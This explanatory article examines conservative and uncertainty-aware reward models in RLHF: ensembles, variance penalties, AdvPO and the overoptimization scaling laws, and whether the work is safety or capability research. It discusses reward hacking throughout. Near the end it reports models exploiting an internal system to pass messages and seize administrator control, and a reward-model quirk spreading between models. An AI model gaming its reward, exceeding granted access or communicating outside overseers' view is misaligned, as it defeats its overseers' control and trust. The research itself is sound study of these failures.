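# Uncertainty-aware and conservative reward models: preventing reward hacking or extending reinforcement learning

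## Reward models, overoptimization and why preventing it has two effects

Uncertainty-aware and conservative reward models are used to train language models by reinforcement learning when the reward comes from a neural network that is sometimes wrong. They lower the reward where the network's score looks unreliable, for instance where several networks trained on the same task disagree. They are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses, a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with that network. Researchers call the language model in training the policy and the reward model's score a proxy reward, because the score only approximates what people want.

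A policy trained hard against a proxy reward tends to produce responses that score well but aren't good. Lowering unreliable rewards makes this less common. It also lets training continue for longer before it stops improving the policy, which developers want for reasons unrelated to safety. People therefore disagree about whether these methods are mainly safety or capability work, and two short formulas from 2022 make that disagreement fairly precise.

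### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. It takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a score r(x, y). Nobody can write down the right score for a response, but people can say which of two responses they prefer, and the Bradley-Terry model connects the two. In the form that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give it, the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

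p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

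Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. The loss is computed only on responses of the kind that people compared. The network still gives a score to text unlike anything in its training data, and training does not limit how wrong that score can be.

### Optimizing against the reward model

In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward the responses that scored well. The standard objective is to maximize

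average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the model from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The unit is the nat: if the policy typically produces its responses ten times as readily as the starting model would have, the divergence is about 2.3 nats. The coefficient λ sets the price of moving. (Most papers write it as β, which invites confusion with a different β in the formulas of 2022.)

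This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Errors in the reward are therefore exponentiated. With λ = 0.1, overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

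In practice, training only approaches that solution, in small steps. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, a second network called the critic predicts how much reward to expect. Each update makes responses more probable if they earn more than predicted and less probable if they earn less. A clipping rule removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than a set fraction in one update.

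Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic, a network typically as large as the policy itself. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and lets the group serve as its own baseline. In the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek gives in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of response i is

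A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Four responses with rewards 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the rewards. If the reward model gives the whole group nearly the same score, the division scales up small differences that may be mostly error, making them as large as the differences in a group with widely spread scores. The clipping rule and the KL term are unchanged.

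The use of the KL penalty has changed. The first group to apply RLHF to language models chose a target divergence and adjusted λ to keep the policy near it. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed λ. By 2026, according to Lambert, many recipes for reasoning models and agents omitted the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In one recipe he helped develop for terminal agents, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set the penalty to zero.

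Best-of-n sampling applies a reward model with no training whatever. One draws n responses from the starting model, scores them all and keeps the highest. This too amounts to a new policy, and the usual formula for its distance from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. For years papers treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when every response is so improbable that n draws rarely include duplicates. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers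 and moderate n, but not for very short answers.

### The experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how true quality changes as a policy is optimized against a reward model. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judgment. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the one the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimization.

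The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it at first, leveled off and then fell. Researchers call this falling stage overoptimization.

One of the prompts used by Gao and colleagues is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scores "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gives that answer 0.48. Out of 100 samples, the proxy's top answer is a sentence about a tornado and its swirling air, which gets 0.90 from the proxy but −0.34 from the gold model. But out of 30,000 samples, the top answer is about potholes, and its gold score is 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues note that single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many of them. The pothole answer's high gold score also shows that the gold model, itself a network, makes errors.

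To describe the averages, they measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold reward of the starting policy to zero. Two formulas fit the data:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs how fast the gold reward rises at the start, and β governs how strongly it bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say that it probably does not hold there. Rafailov and colleagues later found that this formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model.

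Both coefficients vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same across all sizes, so that β alone accounted for the difference between small and large reward models, with larger proxies having a lower β. More comparisons also helped if they were new. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no gain over a single pass, while 8,000 distinct comparisons did much better. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little, since a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although these were the only two sizes compared.

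Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different causes. Some of the proxy's error is noise, so selecting for a high score partly selects responses whose noise happens to raise their score. Under mild assumptions, this slows the rise of the gold reward but never reverses it, and they connect this effect with α. A reversal requires another source of error, and they attribute most of β to responses outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy rewards length, and continues to do so even when the policy's answers are so long that more text no longer helps. On this reading, β measures how badly a reward model fails on unfamiliar text, which is the failure uncertainty-aware methods are meant to address.

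The experiment has three limitations that affect all work built on it. The gold model and the proxies are networks of the same family, so their errors may be more alike than a network's and a person's would be. The setup does not cover any gap between what people mark as better and what they actually want. The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and the authors expect that the formulas may fail for policies that can.

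### Where the curves turn

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak. Setting R to zero gives the distance at which all the gains are lost.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
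|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is used up | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(One caption in the 2022 paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to where it started. Gao and colleagues left it out of their main runs but tested several strengths in a separate set. The strength made no difference to the gold reward at any given KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, where a developer could equally well have stopped an unpenalized run, so Gao and colleagues describe its effect as "akin to early stopping". They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

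### Overoptimization and reward hacking

Newcomers often confuse overoptimization with overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts. But a higher proxy reward no longer means better performance on the actual goal.

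Reward hacking is an older and looser term than overoptimization, for behavior that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing the task. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) retells the stock example of a boat in a racing game that repeatedly crashes into a wall to collect points and never finishes a lap. Many writers hardly separate the two terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, and Rafailov and colleagues treat it as one instance. The terms are still worth separating because overoptimization describes a curve of averages, while reward hacking describes what a policy does. A policy can pad its answers to get a higher score from the reward model while its average quality is still rising.

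*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more strictly, with two conditions. First, the proxy must be reasonable to begin with, meaning that its scores correlate positively with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy (in RLHF, the model before reinforcement learning). Second, a policy optimized for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic, but the cars on the ramps never arrive and total commuting time becomes far worse than with ordinary drivers.

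Under this strict definition, hacking begins well past the peak of the 2022 curves. The starting policy has a gold reward of zero, so hacking begins where R turns negative. For best-of-n, this happens at twice the distance of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it happens at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Between the peak and that point, a policy is overoptimized but still better than the starting policy.

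Training against a proxy reward can leave a policy worse than it was at the start. In a language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, which also used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16. The best setting of a KL penalty gave 16.81, and a penalty on a related quantity, the χ² divergence, gave 16.94. The χ² penalty grows much faster as a response becomes less likely under the base policy, but the difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the spread of the KL runs across random seeds. These results are compatible with the early-stopping result because the two studies make different comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies at the end of training, when a run with no penalty is far past its peak, while Gao and colleagues compare policies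 at equal distance from the base policy. A penalty can therefore prevent a large loss of true reward and still do no better than stopping training at the right time.

### One coefficient, two effects

Suppose a method lowers β and leaves α unchanged. A larger reward model did roughly this in the 2022 experiment, and supporters of ensembles and uncertainty penalties hope their methods will too. The gold reward then rises at every distance for best-of-n and at every distance beyond d = 1 for reinforcement learning. Below d = 1, the reinforcement learning formula is doubtful. A developer who optimizes as hard as before gets a policy that exploits the reward model less.

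Lowering β also moves the peak. In the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the distance of the peak, quadruples its KL divergence and doubles the gold reward there. A peak at 2 nats, or about 19 samples, moves to 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples. The peak is more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning, because its distance depends exponentially on α/β. If α is three times β, cutting β by 10% moves the peak from about 55 nats to about 106 and raises the gold reward there by roughly a quarter. These coefficients are made up, and the formulas shouldn't be expected to hold at every distance, but under them lowering β always moves the peak further out and raises the gold reward there.

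Collecting new human comparisons during training also serves both safety and capability, and few people would classify it as only one or the other. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of retraining the reward model in k rounds, each covering an equal share of the distance d. If the coefficients stay the same from round to round, the gold reward increases by β · d · log k, and its peak is k times as far out and k times as high.

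Work of this kind is dual-use in the AI safety sense, meaning that its results serve both safety and general capability. Lowering β raises the best attainable gold reward, which gives a developer a reason to train further. The KL penalty gives little such reason because, if the 2022 result holds, it restrains the policy without raising that reward.

How much exploitation remains afterwards depends on where the developer stops optimizing. In the best-of-n formula, the term βd² is the reward lost to the downward bend, which Gao and colleagues interpret as mostly due to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. If β is halved and the developer stops at the old distance, this loss halves. If the developer continues to the new peak, both the loss and the gold reward are twice what they were at the old peak. Users of this second policy get better answers on average, but the policy has moved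 much further into the kinds of text where its reward was wrong.

Whether conservative reward models are a safety method or a scaling method depends partly on what ends a training run. If the compute budget or a release date ends it, either well short of the quality peak or at some fixed distance past it, a lower β mostly means less exploitation of the reward model. If developers stop when their evaluations show quality declining, a lower β delays the decline, and they are likely to train further.

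## How ensembles and uncertainty penalties lower an unreliable reward

A reward model's score comes with no measure of its reliability. A summary similar to those in the model's human comparison data and a page of repeated disclaimers can both score 2.5, and reinforcement learning treats them the same. To tell reliable scores from unreliable ones, researchers usually train several reward models on the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ.

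Disagreement between an ensemble's members is informative because, on text unlike the training comparisons, each member's score depends partly on accidents of training that differ between members, such as its random starting weights. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the smallest reward models were right 65.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new samples, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models, and it grew most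 when the KL penalty was weak.

### Combining the scores of five models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe a method that several later papers follow. They trained five copies of one pretrained language model as reward models, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They trained every copy on all the comparisons because copies trained on only some of them would have predicted worse.

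Each response then has K scores, r₁ to r_K, and Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning them into one reward:

mean: μ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K

worst case: min(r₁, …, r_K)

uncertainty-weighted: μ − λσ²

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and λ is the weight of the uncertainty penalty. From here on, β is the weight of the KL divergence penalty, as in most papers, so λ and β no longer have their earlier meanings. The combined score replaces r(x, y) in best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

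Suppose five reward models score three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. A is decent, and all five models give it similar scores. Three models give B a very high score, but the other two don't. C is bad, but all five models score it too high.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 0, −1 | 1.6 | −1 | 0.08 |
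| C | 2.5, 2.6, 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.50 |

Between A and B, the mean picks B. Three high scores outvote two low ones, and for this reason Coste and colleagues don't count the mean as a conservative method: a policy can still profit from a member that overrates its responses. The minimum picks A, because one skeptical member is enough to sink B. The uncertainty-weighted rule also picks A. B's variance is 3.04, half of that is 1.52, and B keeps only 0.08 of its 1.6. (Coste and colleagues divide the squared deviations by K. Many papers divide by K − 1, which would leave B at −0.30, so values of λ from different papers aren't directly comparable.)

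B scores lower than A only if λ is above about 0.2. At λ = 0.1, a value that Coste and colleagues used in some PPO runs, B would still score higher, at 1.30 to A's 1.00. Even a penalty this small can change what a policy learns, because it acts on every update. In runs where a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the variance across ensemble members rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the penalty was added with λ = 0.1.

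Once C is an option, all three rules pick it. Raising λ doesn't help, because C has the same variance as A and stays 1.5 points ahead of A at any setting. This is a shared error, meaning that all members make the same mistake, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in real ensembles too. Coste and colleagues state that the worst-case rule protects against overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

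The minimum has no λ to tune, but it implicitly penalizes disagreement among the members. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the center, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. Adding members therefore lowers the reward further, even for responses that the ensemble judges correctly on average. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum generally performed worse than the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. The standard deviation is in the same unit as the reward, so if all rewards double, a penalty based on it doubles too. A penalty based on the variance quadruples, and λ needs a new value. The median works well when a single score is extreme but badly when the members are split. In the example, it gives B a 3, which ranks B above both A and C.

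### Why the scores need a common zero

Because the scores have no natural zero, a reward model could add any constant c(x) to all its scores for prompt x without changing its loss. This hardly matters for a single model, but it can reverse the result for an ensemble.

Suppose the fifth model adds 10 to every score for the prompt above. It still prefers A to B, and no comparison in the data could reveal the shift. The mean still favors B by 0.6. But B's scores are now 3, 3, 3, 0 and 9, so the minimum no longer reflects the fifth model's low score for B. A's scores are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 11, so the models appear to disagree widely about A. The uncertainty-weighted rule now gives A −5.0 and B −0.7 and picks B. If the fifth model had subtracted 10 instead, its score would be the minimum for every response, and taking the minimum would be the same as using that model alone.

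Eisenstein and colleagues fix this with an extra term in the training loss,

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²,

where η is a small positive number. The term acts only on the sum of the two scores in a training pair and leaves their difference free. Each member therefore centers its scores so that the two responses in a typical training pair average about zero, and a score of 2 means roughly the same for all of them. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, use the same term and warn that practitioners often overlook it. Without it, the standard deviation can be large for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't need the correction, because the labels fix the zero.

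### One formula for all three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their three rules as separate options. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, June 2026) derived all three from one formula. The derivation covers any distribution of possible rewards but is easiest to follow for an ensemble.

Treat the true reward of a response as unknown, and give each member's score a probability of 1/K. Now imagine an opponent who wants the response to look bad and may move probability toward the low scores. Moving it has a price, β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities q₁, …, q_K and the old ones. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

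r̃ = min over q of [ Σ qᵢrᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(K qᵢ) ].

At the lowest point, moving a sliver of probability from one member to another gains nothing. This requires rᵢ + β log(K qᵢ) to have the same value v for every member. Since the total is the average of exactly this quantity under q, the total is v as well. Solving for the probabilities gives K qᵢ = exp((v − rᵢ)/β), and since the qᵢ must add up to one,

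r̃ = v = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the plain average over the members.

For response B with β = 1, the opponent puts 70% of the probability on the score of −1, 26% on the score of 0 and about 1.3% on each score of 3. B's effective reward is 0.26.

The familiar rules sit along the range of β. If β is very large, moving probability costs too much, the opponent leaves it where it was, and r̃ is the mean. If β is close to zero, moving is nearly free, all the probability goes to the lowest score, and r̃ is the minimum. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

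r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this is only the beginning of a series whose later terms involve skewness and the weight of the tails.

B's scores are far from a bell curve, so the two versions can differ a lot:

| β | Corresponding λ | Exact effective reward of B | Bell-curve version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Near 0 | 1.60 (the mean) | 1.60 |
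| 10 | 0.05 | 1.44 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −13.6 |
| Near 0 | Very large | −1 (the minimum) | No lower limit |

With β = 0.1, the bell-curve version gives B a score of −13.6, although the lowest score from any member was −1. Hahami and colleagues point out this failure in their own example of a ten-member ensemble where two members flag a suspect response. They still recommend the bell-curve version as the default for small ensembles, since skewness and tails are hard to estimate from a few scores. The variance is hard to estimate too. They calculate that an estimate from five members has a typical relative error of 71%. The exact formula is also inaccurate with few members, coming out too high on average because a small sample tends to miss the worst cases.

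They also recommend setting the opponent's β equal to the KL coefficient in the policy's own objective, which leaves no λ to tune. They do this for simplicity and say that the two need not be equal. Coste and colleagues, for example, often trained with a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the tied formula gives λ = 50, or 500 times the 0.1 they used in some PPO runs. When training omits the KL penalty, the tied formula becomes the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for ensemble members whose spread doesn't match their actual error. If so, developers will have to keep tuning it until they have better uncertainty estimates. The paper is purely a derivation and doesn't test the tied value in training. The unification is still useful because it shows what each rule assumes about the reward model's errors.

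### Flipping the signs gives a bonus

Hahami and colleagues reach a mirror image of the formula from a starting point without an opponent. They begin with the reward-tilted solution of the training objective, which contains the multiplier exp(r/β). When the reward is uncertain, one can average this multiplier over the possible rewards. The effective reward that produces the averaged multiplier is

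β log E[exp(r/β)],

the earlier formula with both minus signs gone. The exponential is so steep that a chance of a high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a low one, so the result never falls below the mean. For a bell curve it is μ + σ²/(2β), and the penalty has become a bonus for uncertainty. With β = 1, B scores 2.51 and narrowly beats even C, which scores 2.50.

The paper calls this the optimistic branch and describes it as the optimal Bayesian use of an uncertain reward model, given its assumptions, if robustness is of no concern. So uncertainty alone doesn't justify a conservative reward. Averaging the training objective over the possible rewards doesn't produce a penalty either, because the reward enters the objective linearly and the result is the plain mean. The reason for subtracting a penalty has to be distrust of the estimates. Optimization favors responses that the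 ensemble happens to overrate, and averaging five imperfect networks doesn't correct for this.

An uncertainty bonus makes sense when people will label the results, because it steers the policy toward responses whose labels would most improve the reward model. Yang and colleagues list several studies that use reward uncertainty this way. The same networks and uncertainty estimates can supply either a bonus or a penalty.

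### Cheaper sources of uncertainty

Five full reward models take up five times the memory of one for as long as the policy trains, and each response has to pass through all of them. Coste and colleagues consider the cost modest, because each member is only a fine-tuned copy of an existing model, while a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, object that large ensembles are impractical and that developers would get more from one larger reward model. They ran PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and compared two ways of estimating its uncertainty. An estimate computed from that model alone rose along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are only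 slightly larger, did not rise steadily with the gap on Reddit summaries, and using five such models didn't help. (The small models came from an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, not from Meta itself, so size may not be the only cause.)

**Several heads on one network.** Most of a reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called the embedding, and a small final layer called the head turns the embedding into a score. The members of an ensemble can share everything but the head. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy reached about the same gold reward as with three separate models, and the shared model needed one training pass over the comparisons, while each separate model got three.

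Heads trained on the same fixed embedding can end up too similar. A lightly regularized linear head has a single best setting for a given set of comparisons, and all the heads approach it if they train long enough. Yang and colleagues counter this, in an ensemble of slightly larger heads, by pulling each head toward its own random starting values. The heads still agree where the comparisons determine the answer, but elsewhere each stays near its starting point, so their scores spread out. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving earlier found only a weak relationship between the disagreement of heads on a shared network and the actual error. They suspect that their own results differ because the tasks were different.

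Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 1.6% as many numbers to train. An ensemble can store one large network and a separate set of corrections for each member. Because the corrections act throughout the network, members can differ in how they embed a response as well as in how they score the embedding. But five members still require five passes per response, which Zhang, Ton and colleagues consider a serious bottleneck.

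**Bayesian last layer.** This method needs only one head and calculates how far other heads could differ from it and still fit the data. Let z be the embedding of a response. Yang and colleagues build a matrix from the differences between the preferred and rejected embeddings in the training pairs,

H = κI + Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ,

where κ is a small constant and I the identity matrix. The uncertainty of a new response is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Suppose embeddings had just two coordinates, and the responses in 100 training pairs differed by one unit along the first coordinate and never along the second. With κ = 1, a response one unit out along the first coordinate has an uncertainty of about 0.1, and one that lies a unit out along the second has an uncertainty of 1. The calculation adds next to nothing to the cost of running the reward model once. However, it takes the embedding as given, so it can't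 register that the network has misread the response. And if those 100 comparisons favored longer answers for a bad reason, the method would be confidently wrong about length.

A reward model can also output a distribution instead of a single score. According to Hahami and colleagues, a method Nicolai Dorka published in 2024 trains the model to predict several quantiles of the reward, such as the value that the reward has a 10% chance of falling below, and then optimizes the lower ones. Related models predict a mean and a variance. Yang and colleagues classify the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty, meaning noise in the judgments that more data would not remove. Ensembles and Bayesian heads are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few comparisons.

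If half of all readers like blunt answers and half dislike them, a reward model can predict this split perfectly. A penalty on the spread of its predicted rewards would then punish bluntness, although the model has made no error. Nothing in the training data also forces the predicted distribution to widen on the strange text that a heavily optimized policy produces. A quantile output takes little computation, but it seems poorly suited to detecting the errors that Gao and colleagues blamed for the eventual fall in the gold reward.

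| Source of uncertainty | What must be stored | Passes per response | What the spread reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained ensemble | K networks | K | Limited comparisons and accidents of pretraining |
| Fine-tuned ensemble | K networks | K | Limited comparisons |
| LoRA ensemble | One network, K sets of corrections | K | Limited comparisons |
| Several heads | One network, K heads | One | Limited comparisons, with a shared embedding |
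| Bayesian last layer | One network, one matrix | One | Limited comparisons, with a shared embedding |
| Quantile or variance output | One network | One | Mostly noise in human judgments |

The method in the first row takes the most compute because it requires pretraining K language models from scratch. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters and found these ensembles more robust than ensembles fine-tuned from a single pretrained model. Another option is to merge several sets of weights into one network. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) does this with the specialized parts of a single reward model. Merging reduces the compute to that of one model but leaves no disagreement to measure.

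Yang and colleagues compared four methods on equal terms: an ensemble of heads, a LoRA ensemble, a Bayesian last layer and a method that randomly switches off parts of the embedding. They rewarded a method for being confident and right and penalized it for being confident and wrong, counting it as confident when its intervals for the two responses in a pair did not overlap. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The starting network mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that rely on a fixed embedding did much better with a network already tuned as a reward model, and fell behind the other two when they started from a general-purpose one. Yang and colleagues tested the methods on a fixed benchmark of response pairs and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so their ranking doesn't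 show which method would detect a policy drifting into text that the reward model overrates.

### AdvPO: one opponent for all responses

Every penalty so far treats each response separately. Zhang, Ton and colleagues propose adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), in which the opponent must choose a single reward function and apply it to everything the policy writes. This is less pessimistic. If one reward model scores two responses 2 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 2, taking the minimum for each response gives 0 and 0. But the average is 1 under either model, so an opponent who has to pick one of them can't push the average any lower.

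AdvPO gets its range of plausible reward functions from a single reward model. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and lets the opponent vary the head within a region around the trained one. The region is narrow in directions that are common among the embeddings of the training responses and wide in directions that are rare. A matrix M, the sum of zzᵀ over those embeddings plus a small constant term, determines the region's shape. Unlike the matrix H above, which uses differences between pairs, M uses single responses, so a trait that all the training responses share counts as common even if no comparison tested it.

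Zhang, Ton and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward's error is with high probability at most b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) plus a constant, where b sets the size of the region. In practice they choose b by trying several values instead of calculating it, and keep one that stops uncertainty from climbing late in training while still giving a high reward on validation prompts. The theorem therefore motivates the method without guaranteeing its result.

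The opponent could still make everything look bad at once, and AdvPO prevents this with reference responses, for instance good answers written by people. It scores the policy by its lead over them, with the same head for both. The opponent's best choice then has an exact solution, and the policy maximizes

average lead over the references − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g),

minus the usual KL term. Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the references. The penalty depends on how far the policy as a whole has moved in unfamiliar directions. If all its answers grow longer together, g grows and the penalty with it. If one answer is odd in one direction and another is equally odd in the opposite direction, the two cancel and cost nothing. The same feature that makes AdvPO less pessimistic could therefore hide scattered exploits.

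Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested AdvPO on 7-billion-parameter models trained on real human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and people settled the cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on 75% of the prompts and lost on 18%. It beat a per-response penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate by 67% to 30%. On general assistant dialogues, it led PPO by only 31% to 20%, and the rest were ties.

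The reference responses seem to account for much of AdvPO's lead. When PPO also received them, the lead on the summaries shrank to 55% against 39%, a gap that could be chance on 100 prompts. AdvPO without references lost to the full version by 17% to 74%. The main comparisons don't include AdvPO without references against the per-response penalty, which also had none, so they can't show how much of the lead comes from using a single opponent for all responses.

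## The view that these methods mainly prevent misbehavior

The argument for counting conservative reward models as safety work is that developers without them may well train just as long, on a reward that teaches the policy to cheat. A developer with a plain reward model could stop training before the gold reward falls, but real training has no gold model to show when that happens, and the proxy reward is still rising.

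Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives three honest answers a reward of 1 and an exploit a reward of 3. The exploit's advantage is then about 1.7 and each honest answer's is about −0.6, so the update makes the exploit more likely and the honest answers less likely. An uncertainty penalty of 3 lowers the exploit's reward to 0 and flips the sign of all four advantages. A penalty of 1 leaves the advantages unchanged, because the exploit still scores highest and GRPO divides by a smaller standard deviation.

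The blog post *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects to the term "reward hacking" for this reason. When every update makes an exploit more likely, training gives the policy no information that its developers dislike the exploit. The post therefore attributes the fault to the reward rather than the policy.

Developers sometimes keep training after they find an exploit. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked that control, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, and within days the models had found another way to communicate through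 the same system. This is one decision by one company, and the exploit was a security hole, not a flaw in a learned reward.

Flaws in learned rewards can persist too. OpenAI built a reward model to favor a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The policy learned to mention them. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on that policy's outputs, and according to Rogero several models picked up the same habit. A harmful habit, such as hiding bad news, could pass from model to model in the same way.

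### Cheating that spreads

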